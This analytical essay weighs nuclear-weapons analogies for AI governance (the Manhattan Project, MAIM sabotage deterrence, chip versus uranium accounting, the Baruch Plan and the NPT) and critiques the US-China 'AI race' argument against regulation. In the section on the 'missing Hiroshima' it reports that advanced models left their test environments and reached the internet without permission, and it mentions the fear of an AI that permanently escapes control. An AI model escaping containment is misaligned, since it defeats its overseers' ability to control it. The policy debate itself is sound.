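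With AI, as with the atomic bomb, scientists see a powerful technology coming, a government fears that an enemy will get it first, and money can speed up the engineering. But AI has private funding that the bomb lacked. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly $35 billion at today's prices, and no private company would have paid for it. The historian Niall Ferguson reports an estimate that technology companies will invest up to $9 trillion in AI over five years. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, doubts that their revenues can justify such sums, but a shortage of capital is not what limits AI development. A state programme would have to contribute something other than money, such as secrecy or military direction.

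The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, since the device tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 would either explode or fail. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the bomb's value as "binary", because getting one transforms a country's position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The first country to reach human-level AI might therefore have to keep improving it to stay ahead. The essay concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, and people who want a crash programme are usually betting on that.

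The Manhattan Project is a strange precedent for winning a race, because Germany, the main rival, had largely dropped out. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. In 1942 the German army gave up on building one in time for the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American laboratory at Los Alamos, apparently the only scientist to resign on grounds of conscience. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious programme. According to Gibbons, Einstein later called signing the letter his greatest regret.

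The Americans could not have known any of this in 1939, when it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. But learning the truth in 1944 did not slow the project, which counts against the precedent. The history of the 1940s cannot show whether China is racing for superintelligence.

Wartime secrecy also failed to preserve the American lead for as long as officials expected. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, when the CIA still thought 1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Historians usually credit the spies with saving the Soviet programme a year or two.

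*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson for AI from this history. He doubts that a leading company could stop just short of a very powerful system and use its head start for safety work, as some AI researchers hope, because ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos, and rivals would be close behind. His inference holds up well because it requires only a secret worth stealing and a state that wants it, not that AI resemble a bomb.

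### Deterrence by sabotage

Strategists commonly attribute the absence of a nuclear war between the superpowers to mutual assured destruction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that the doctrine requires both sides to have weapons that can survive the other's first strike. Each side would then face near-certain retaliation for an attack, so neither has a reason to launch one.

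In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang adapted this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project, sabotage the training run with a cyberattack and, if that failed, strike the data centre. Since each side knows this, neither would try to build one. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect it to provoke such sabotage.

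Mutual assured destruction and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both depend on each side being vulnerable to the other. But mutual assured destruction threatens a country that uses its weapons, while MAIM threatens a country that is about to acquire superintelligence. The difference matters because a large nuclear attack would be unmistakable, whereas a company close to superintelligence might look from outside like one training its next product. Rivals would have to guess, and a wrong guess could lead them to attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone.

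MAIM therefore has more in common with preventive attacks on nuclear programmes than with Cold War deterrence, and the record of such attacks is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 raid pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. Around 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges, which delayed its nuclear programme but did not stop it. All three countries were much weaker than their attackers. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

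The same theory can support the opposite advice. Hatz also describes a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues (2022) that states should threaten to retaliate against attacks on essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist fairly peacefully. That threat would protect the data centres that must stay exposed for MAIM to work.

The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth favours nuclear metaphors in writing about AI, but he thinks Oppenheimer's is too optimistic for AI. Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth prefers an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would light a match on purpose, but every provocation raises the chance of an accident.

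The Cold War came close to an accidental nuclear war. A Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026, which appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, describes how a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. If luck helped prevent a nuclear war, deterrence deserves less credit than its admirers give it, and so does an AI doctrine that relies on deterrence's reputation.

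### Counting uranium and counting chips

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" depend on a comparison with nuclear materials. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can look for them. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

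Producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment takes substantial industry. Each kilogram of enriched product requires (p − w)/(n − w) kilograms of natural uranium, where p, n and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, in natural uranium and in the waste. With shares of 90 percent, 0.711 percent and 0.3 percent, that is about 218 kilograms. About 28 kilograms of the enriched metal contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and making it takes around six tonnes of natural uranium. A thousand fairly modern centrifuges would need roughly a year to produce the metal. Intelligence agencies can watch for every step, from mining the ore to building and running the plant.

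A finished AI model is a set of files. DeepSeek's R1, which people called a Sputnik moment, has 671 billion parameters, and its published weights take up about 700 gigabytes. They can be copied in about an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit per second. Uranium accounting detects theft by checking that all the material that entered a plant is either still there or accounted for elsewhere. This method would not detect the theft of weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

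The closest nuclear parallel to model weights is design information, which governments have also struggled to contain. In 1979 the US Department of Energy sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that he had pieced this together from publicly available information. A judge reluctantly granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper published similar material.

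Supporters of control answer that chips can fill the role of uranium, because companies need thousands of them to train a leading model and very few firms can make them. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear framework but reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, that TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates their design. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

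Chips fill part of the gap. They limit who can train a leading model and how many copies a thief could run, since stolen weights can't run without hardware. But chips are much harder to count than uranium. They emit no radiation, which makes them harder to detect, as Hatz notes even in work that favours controlling them. Nvidia sells them by the million for ordinary business, and smugglers have taken large numbers into China, according to AI Frontiers.

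The amount of computing power that matters also keeps changing, unlike the physics behind the 25-kilogram figure. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a limit meant to catch the same ability would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years, which for a model like DeepSeek's would mean a few hundred chips.

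Another difference, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist design a poison. Röhrlich disagrees about nuclear technology. She writes that the line was itself negotiated, and that most proliferation crises arose from opposing views of where it ran. In the long dispute with Iran, for example, Iran insisted that its right to peaceful nuclear energy included enriching uranium. If Röhrlich is right, the lack of an obvious boundary in AI is a weaker objection to the analogy than it appears, because diplomats would have to negotiate a boundary in either case.

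The limits states can agree on depend heavily on what they can detect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and Moscow offered three. That August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect them from a distance. Underground testing continued for decades. Hatz reports that the researcher Mauricio Baker, drawing on the history of verification, argued that AI treaties might be about as checkable as nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared the technical methods early. The test ban suggests a less hopeful possibility, that governments would regulate the large data centres they can find while work moved to sites hidden from them.

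### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The American government began with a more radical idea than inspection. In March 1946 a committee that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to reactors. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in June, adding that no country should be able to veto punishment of a violator. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. In July, during the talks, it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan.

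Hatz summarises two studies that draw different lessons from this failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe see value in the proposal having received serious attention at all. For a few years after the war, officials discussed ideas that would normally have ended their careers. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American superiority permanent, and that China would see a similar AI proposal in the same way. The two readings are compatible, and together they suggest that the United States would need to make an early concession in any offer on AI.

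Twelve years passed between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA in 1957, and almost twenty-five before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had the bomb as well. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Boudreaux and his colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both preferred that few countries have nuclear weapons.

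People who cite the treaty as a success have a strong statistic. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. The Foreign Affairs essay, in Minval Politika's version, disputes how much of the credit belongs to the treaty and the agency:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under American pressure, which included a threat to withdraw military support.
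- Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended.
- India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to resist pressure, and got it.

This list is persuasive, though it probably understates the importance of inspectors. A government that renounces weapons for its own reasons still wants proof that its neighbour has done the same, which the IAEA supplies. The agency has also failed badly at times. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites without discovering the country's secret weapons programme.

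Critics of the nuclear model suggest other starting points for AI policy. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would regulate behaviour where technology cannot be contained. They cite the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which each navy warns the other before dangerous manoeuvres, and imagine similar notice before a large training run. On the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home was the more urgent task, as it had been with nuclear weapons.

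### The responsible scientist

AI executives are often compared to the atomic physicists. The Foreign Affairs essay reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Szilard. AI Frontiers notes that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended an institution like the IAEA.

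The comparison to Szilard emphasises a person who understands a danger before governments do and feels responsible for it. It does not point to a single policy, because Szilard pursued three in six years. In early 1939 he asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, so that Germany would not learn from them. That summer he helped persuade the American government to look into a bomb. In July 1945 he gathered signatures for a petition, which never reached President Truman, against using the bomb on Japan without a warning and a chance to surrender.

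Despite Szilard's attempt at secrecy, a French team published its measurements in April 1939. American journals began withholding papers in 1940, but two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their absence, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. According to Hatz, Katja Grace, an AI researcher who studied the episode, concluded that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success, though he probably made physicists more aware of what their work could do.

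Officials listened to the physicists much more closely when they offered a weapon than when they advised restraint. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the bomb and discouraged the circulation of Szilard's petition there. He later helped write the plan for international control. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered one three months later. The government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

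Scientists did better when they organised. In late 1945, veterans of the project formed an association that became the Federation of American Scientists (2026) the next year. Its members lobbied Congress, which in 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army. The nearest equivalents in AI are the employees Gibbons mentions, who campaign for regulation or resign in public.

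A chief executive fits the role of atomic scientist poorly. Szilard had nothing to sell and could only advise and petition, but the head of an AI company decides whether a model goes on sale and profits if it does. Gibbons suggests a different nuclear counterpart, the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A profile in The New Yorker quoted a former colleague of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who doubted that Altman should have "his finger on the button". Gibbons finds the parallel useful up to a point. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers may refuse an illegal order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Comparing executives to presidents instead of to Oppenheimer shifts attention from their consciences to demands for outside control.

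### The missing Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. The Foreign Affairs essay makes the same point about public pressure. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The reports alarmed Washington, but the incidents caused no large-scale harm and were remote from most people's lives.

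Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the two bombings convinced leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several of the people who built the early nuclear order thought they could not prevent their spread. Governments first responded to Hiroshima with national measures. Within two weeks Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

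President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. According to Röhrlich, he wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks and to turn public attention away from the bomb. An agency for AI could have equally mixed purposes. Companies that propose one may want both safety and public acceptance of their product.

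Two other events, neither of them a nuclear attack, probably did more to produce particular agreements. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and set off a worldwide campaign against testing. In 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed the partial test ban.

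A disaster was not sufficient to produce an agreement, since the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy collapsed within a year and a half of Hiroshima. Nuclear history cannot show whether a disaster was necessary, because every agreement came after 1945 and there is no comparable case without a Hiroshima. Ferguson observes that Americans are turning against AI before they have felt most of its effects, which suggests that alarm, at least, does not require a catastrophe.

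*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like a nuclear winter than a nuclear attack, and that equating it with an attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, so harvests might fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Later models gave milder results, and researchers still disagree about the size of the effect.

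The comparison with nuclear winter draws attention to indirect damage that spreads through connected systems and is hard to predict. CISAC's examples are disinformation, polarisation and fabricated media, which it says are already disrupting society. It suggests monitoring and resilience, with less emphasis on one decisive moment. Nuclear winter also shows that a calculation can influence leaders, since Mikhail Gorbachev later called the research a great stimulus to act.

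The CISAC version of the nuclear winter analogy has two weaknesses. A nuclear winter follows a nuclear war, but the CISAC version has no corresponding event, so it more closely resembles a slow accumulation of harm. People who worry about existential risk would also object that it leaves out what they fear most, a system that permanently escapes control.

### Whether a poor likeness can still help

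Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, offers the most systematic defence of nuclear comparisons. She searched two large databases of academic articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and followed up their references. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and proposals to extend existing law to particular military uses of AI. Forty-three works remained.

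Hatz sorted them by the problem they addressed. Some cover the first attempts by scientists and governments to control nuclear technology. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, including MAIM, or with international institutions and agreements. A newer group concerns domestic safety regulation and draws on nuclear power stations as well as industries such as aviation. Its proposals are more modest and, in her view, more hopeful. One would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Another would copy the rules that make nuclear plant operators liable for accidents up to a limit and require them to carry insurance.

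Many critics list the differences between AI and nuclear technology and conclude that the comparison fails. Hatz replies that much of the research using the comparison does not depend on a close likeness. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. They also learn what to avoid from cases such as the Baruch Plan, and they can learn from the differences themselves, for example by working out why uranium accounting would not work for software. The boldness of the 1946 proposals also makes it respectable to discuss equally bold ones now.

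The first two replies are convincing about scholarship. A reader of Ord or Baker learns about the differences as well as the similarities, because Hatz's selection rules favoured work that examined the nuclear record, but a television audience that hears "Manhattan Project" gets only the similarities. The claim about boldness is more troubling, because the analogy makes an extreme proposal seem respectable to an audience whether or not the proposal is any good. The Manhattan Project does this for a crash programme, and the Baruch Plan does it for world government of AI. Only experiments can show whether nuclear wording changes public opinion.

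Other defenders of the analogy think the likeness is close enough. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, prefers nuclear weapons to electrification as a guide because AI and nuclear weapons both bring risks to whole systems, and both began with brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. Ferguson, who makes the fullest case, compares the present with the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He treats Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, as the equivalent of the bomb. He fears that China, expecting to fall further behind, might move against Taiwan to gain control of TSMC's factories. Ferguson wants the companies to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, and the two governments to agree on a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Mythos.

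Ferguson calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect", and its imperfections affect his conclusion. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Seven weeks after his paper, Kimi K3 had overtaken American models on some coding tests, although it remained far behind in hacking. A treaty to keep such models scarce would have to come into force before they spread, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force a quarter of a century after the first atomic bomb.

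A harder problem is that he expects China to want an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, yet he writes that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces. The fate of the Baruch Plan supports his account of Moscow. He may be right about China, since a government that fears an attack has a reason to negotiate. But Beijing would have to accept an agreement from a position of weakness, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946.

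## The argument that AI is a race with China

Ferguson wants an arms control agreement because he thinks the United States is ahead of China in a contest that could end badly for both. American companies and officials have talked about this contest since 2017, but most have drawn other conclusions. Some have asked for bigger military budgets or limits on chip exports, others for freedom to export chips, and a great many for fewer rules on AI companies.

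The evidence is speeches, advertisements, government plans and lobbying papers, and studies of them. These documents show what speakers asked for and how they justified it. They are weaker evidence of what the speakers believed, and even weaker evidence of whether the argument changed anyone's decision.

### Who has used the race frame

Transformer's history of the race frame in Washington is detailed but written from a critic's perspective. Its author based it on a paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the best-known opponents of describing AI as a race. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks the history covers.

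According to this account, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. China had nothing to do with the scandal, but he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator proposed it.

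Military contractors used the race frame to promote their business. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that whichever country built AI into its military fastest would win. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code linking to a five-point plan.

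Six weeks later Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM and opposed an American crash programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the paper's warning that officials afraid of losing might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, which Wang and his co-authors called "global Russian roulette". Wang could consistently want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and fear a sprint to superintelligence, but the advertisement, which used the word "war", did not make that distinction.

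Companies have also used the frame against particular laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the government's forthcoming AI plan. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In its own submission, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.

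That May, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". The House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Advertisements quoted in Lawfare supported the ban with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand." Abiri calls the link between AI leadership and national security a nearly irresistible argument against regulation. The Senate nevertheless removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

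The race frame had more success in the White House. According to New Digital Age, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and it cites victory in the space race as the model. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an order on testing new models hours before he was due to sign it, saying "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a weaker version that lets companies volunteer their models for government tests 30 days before release, instead of 90.

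Others have used the argument in planning disputes and elections. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece from October 2026, quotes the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah despite local opposition. If Americans want China to take over their democracy, he said, they should "just stop building data centers". A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to oppose, among other things, policies that would help China gain the lead in AI. Some groups have paid influencers to spread similar warnings.

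### Safety advocates and chip sellers

People who worry about existential risk have used the race frame too, mostly to argue for limits on chip exports. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer attributes part of the preparatory work to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and served on the National Security Commission on AI. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies. Its members would build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to do the same, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined the democratic side.

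Nvidia, which sells the chips, also says it wants America to win, but it calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks has similarly defined victory as a world that runs on American chips and software. Phenomenal World (2025) suggests that the goal changed because American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad. The US government has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

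These opposite policies follow from different ideas of winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory, which resembles being first to a nuclear weapon, from economic victory, which resembles securing oil. A government seeking military victory would keep its best technology from everyone it distrusts, including neutral countries that might pass it on, while one seeking economic victory would sell to as many countries as possible. A speaker who promises only to "win" can avoid saying which kind of victory they mean.

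### The argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". Speakers rarely give the reasoning in full, but it has four steps:

1. The United States and China are in one contest that one of them can win.
2. The winner will gain power that lasts.
3. Safety rules slow the leading country more than its rival.
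4. The United States should therefore have as few safety rules as possible.

A person can accept any of the first three claims and reject the others. For example, someone could agree that China is a dangerous rival and still think that testing models takes almost no time.

### One contest or several

Critics of the race framing argue that AI has no finish line. Writers in Lawfare describe military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. AGI is the finish line usually proposed, but Trump's own advisers disagree about it. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction", but the administration continued to describe AI as a race.

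The two countries also seem to be spending money on different things. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of building AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are racing along "other axes", namely efficiency, adoption and physical machines such as robots. If he is right, each country could be ahead by its own measure.

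However, a country can still suffer from falling behind in a contest that has no finish line. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did before the aircraft carrier made its battleships obsolete. The competition over carriers had no end point either, but Britain was badly hurt by its slowness to adopt them. This is a good reason to pay attention to what China does with AI, but it doesn't justify the claim that one breakthrough will decide the contest.

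### How long a lead lasts

Abiri argues that AI leads disappear too fast to be worth sacrificing safety for. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) estimates that China used to take 12 to 14 months to match leading American models and now takes two or three, and that this change happened while the United States was tightening chip controls.

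These figures probably overstate how close the countries are. By 2024 the leading models were answering about 90% of MMLU questions correctly, which left little room for a wide gap between them. Chatbot Arena records which answers users prefer, and most users don't ask the models to hack into computer networks. On a 2026 hacking test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as leading American models. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, wrote that American companies had regained some of their advantage over the previous year, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos as an example.

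The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Epoch's figure compares two sites rather than national totals, but Abiri cites an estimate that the United States had about ten times China's total AI computing capacity in 2025.

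Chinese companies have nearly matched American models on many tests with much less computing power, which counts against the idea that a hardware lead automatically becomes a lasting lead in ability. People who expect a lasting lead reply that AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI. A country with ten times the computing power could then run many more automated researchers, and a lead of a few months might grow very quickly. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think its early stages are arguably visible in AI companies' use of AI to write their code.

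Even a large lead might not bring lasting power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a country could protect its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, in which case China could still deter an American attack. The Lowy Institute's writer thinks that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind an American superintelligence, so the United States would gain a monopoly only if its advantage were decisive at once. Nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would behave in a war, so the claim that victory would last depends mostly on assumptions.

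### Whether rules slow the leader more

China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States has, so it is the most direct test of whether regulation makes a country lose. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must test the models they offer to the public and then register them. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and a model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Regulators require companies to screen their training data in a similar way.

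Sheehan reports that these rules caused delays at first. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But within about eighteen months, DeepSeek had released models that alarmed American investors. Sheehan does not think regulation helped China catch up. He credits the country's researchers and the resources of companies such as Alibaba, and thinks access to money, talent and computing power matters far more than policy.

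This is one case, and a supporter of deregulation can say that China would have caught up sooner without the rules. Abiri's account partly supports that reply, since regulators made the final 2023 rules milder than the draft by dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand that everything a model produced be true. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulators are deliberately lenient to give their companies a short-term advantage. Sheehan and Zhang are partly describing different things, since the rules are strict about political speech and much looser where strictness would hold the industry back. Even so, the Chinese tests are far more demanding than the voluntary American ones that Trump at first rejected as a threat to the lead.

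Abiri also cites evidence that well-designed rules encourage innovation, but much of it comes from research on environmental regulation. Car emissions standards may well have helped electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD, but car companies can charge more for cleaner cars. It is less clear that customers will pay more for a chatbot that is less likely to help someone make a weapon.

If American models lead by two or three months, making every American company wait 30 days before a release would shrink the public lead by a third to a half. But a company waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next. Chinese companies also learn from American models by distilling them once they are on sale, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing with Kimi K3, so holding back a release could delay Chinese companies too. A rule that limited training, such as a pause, would be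 much more likely to slow American companies.

American use of Chinese models also weakens the claim that rules decide the outcome. The House committees that compared the spread of Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users. These companies chose models from a more regulated country because the models were cheap, adaptable and good enough. The committees recommended excluding them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would mean more regulation. The race frame therefore supports extensive government intervention, including export controls, purchasing bans and subsidies, as long as the intervention mainly burdens China or helps American companies.

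### What a lead is for

The first three claims are not enough to justify having few rules. The speed gained must also be worth more than the safety lost. Some of the people most worried about AI instead want a lead so that there is time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. He later started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion.

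*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model that shows what is right about this idea and what it leaves out. Two teams are trying to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its precaution, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* measures enmity, so a team with *e* = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

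Suppose both teams know that the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average, where *s* is the leader's precaution. To win instead, the follower must cut its own precaution to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. It will hold back only if

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

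The leader can therefore take precautions only up to Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, it can take a precaution of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the chance falls back to 50 percent.

In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a bigger lead allows more safety. But enmity matters just as much, and a campaign to convince both countries that defeat would be intolerable could cancel any safety gained from the lead. The model cannot show whether there is a race, because it assumes a single winner and a direct trade-off between speed and safety, which are the claims in dispute. It also shows only how much precaution a leader could take and still win. A government that sees no need for precautions may use its whole lead to go faster.

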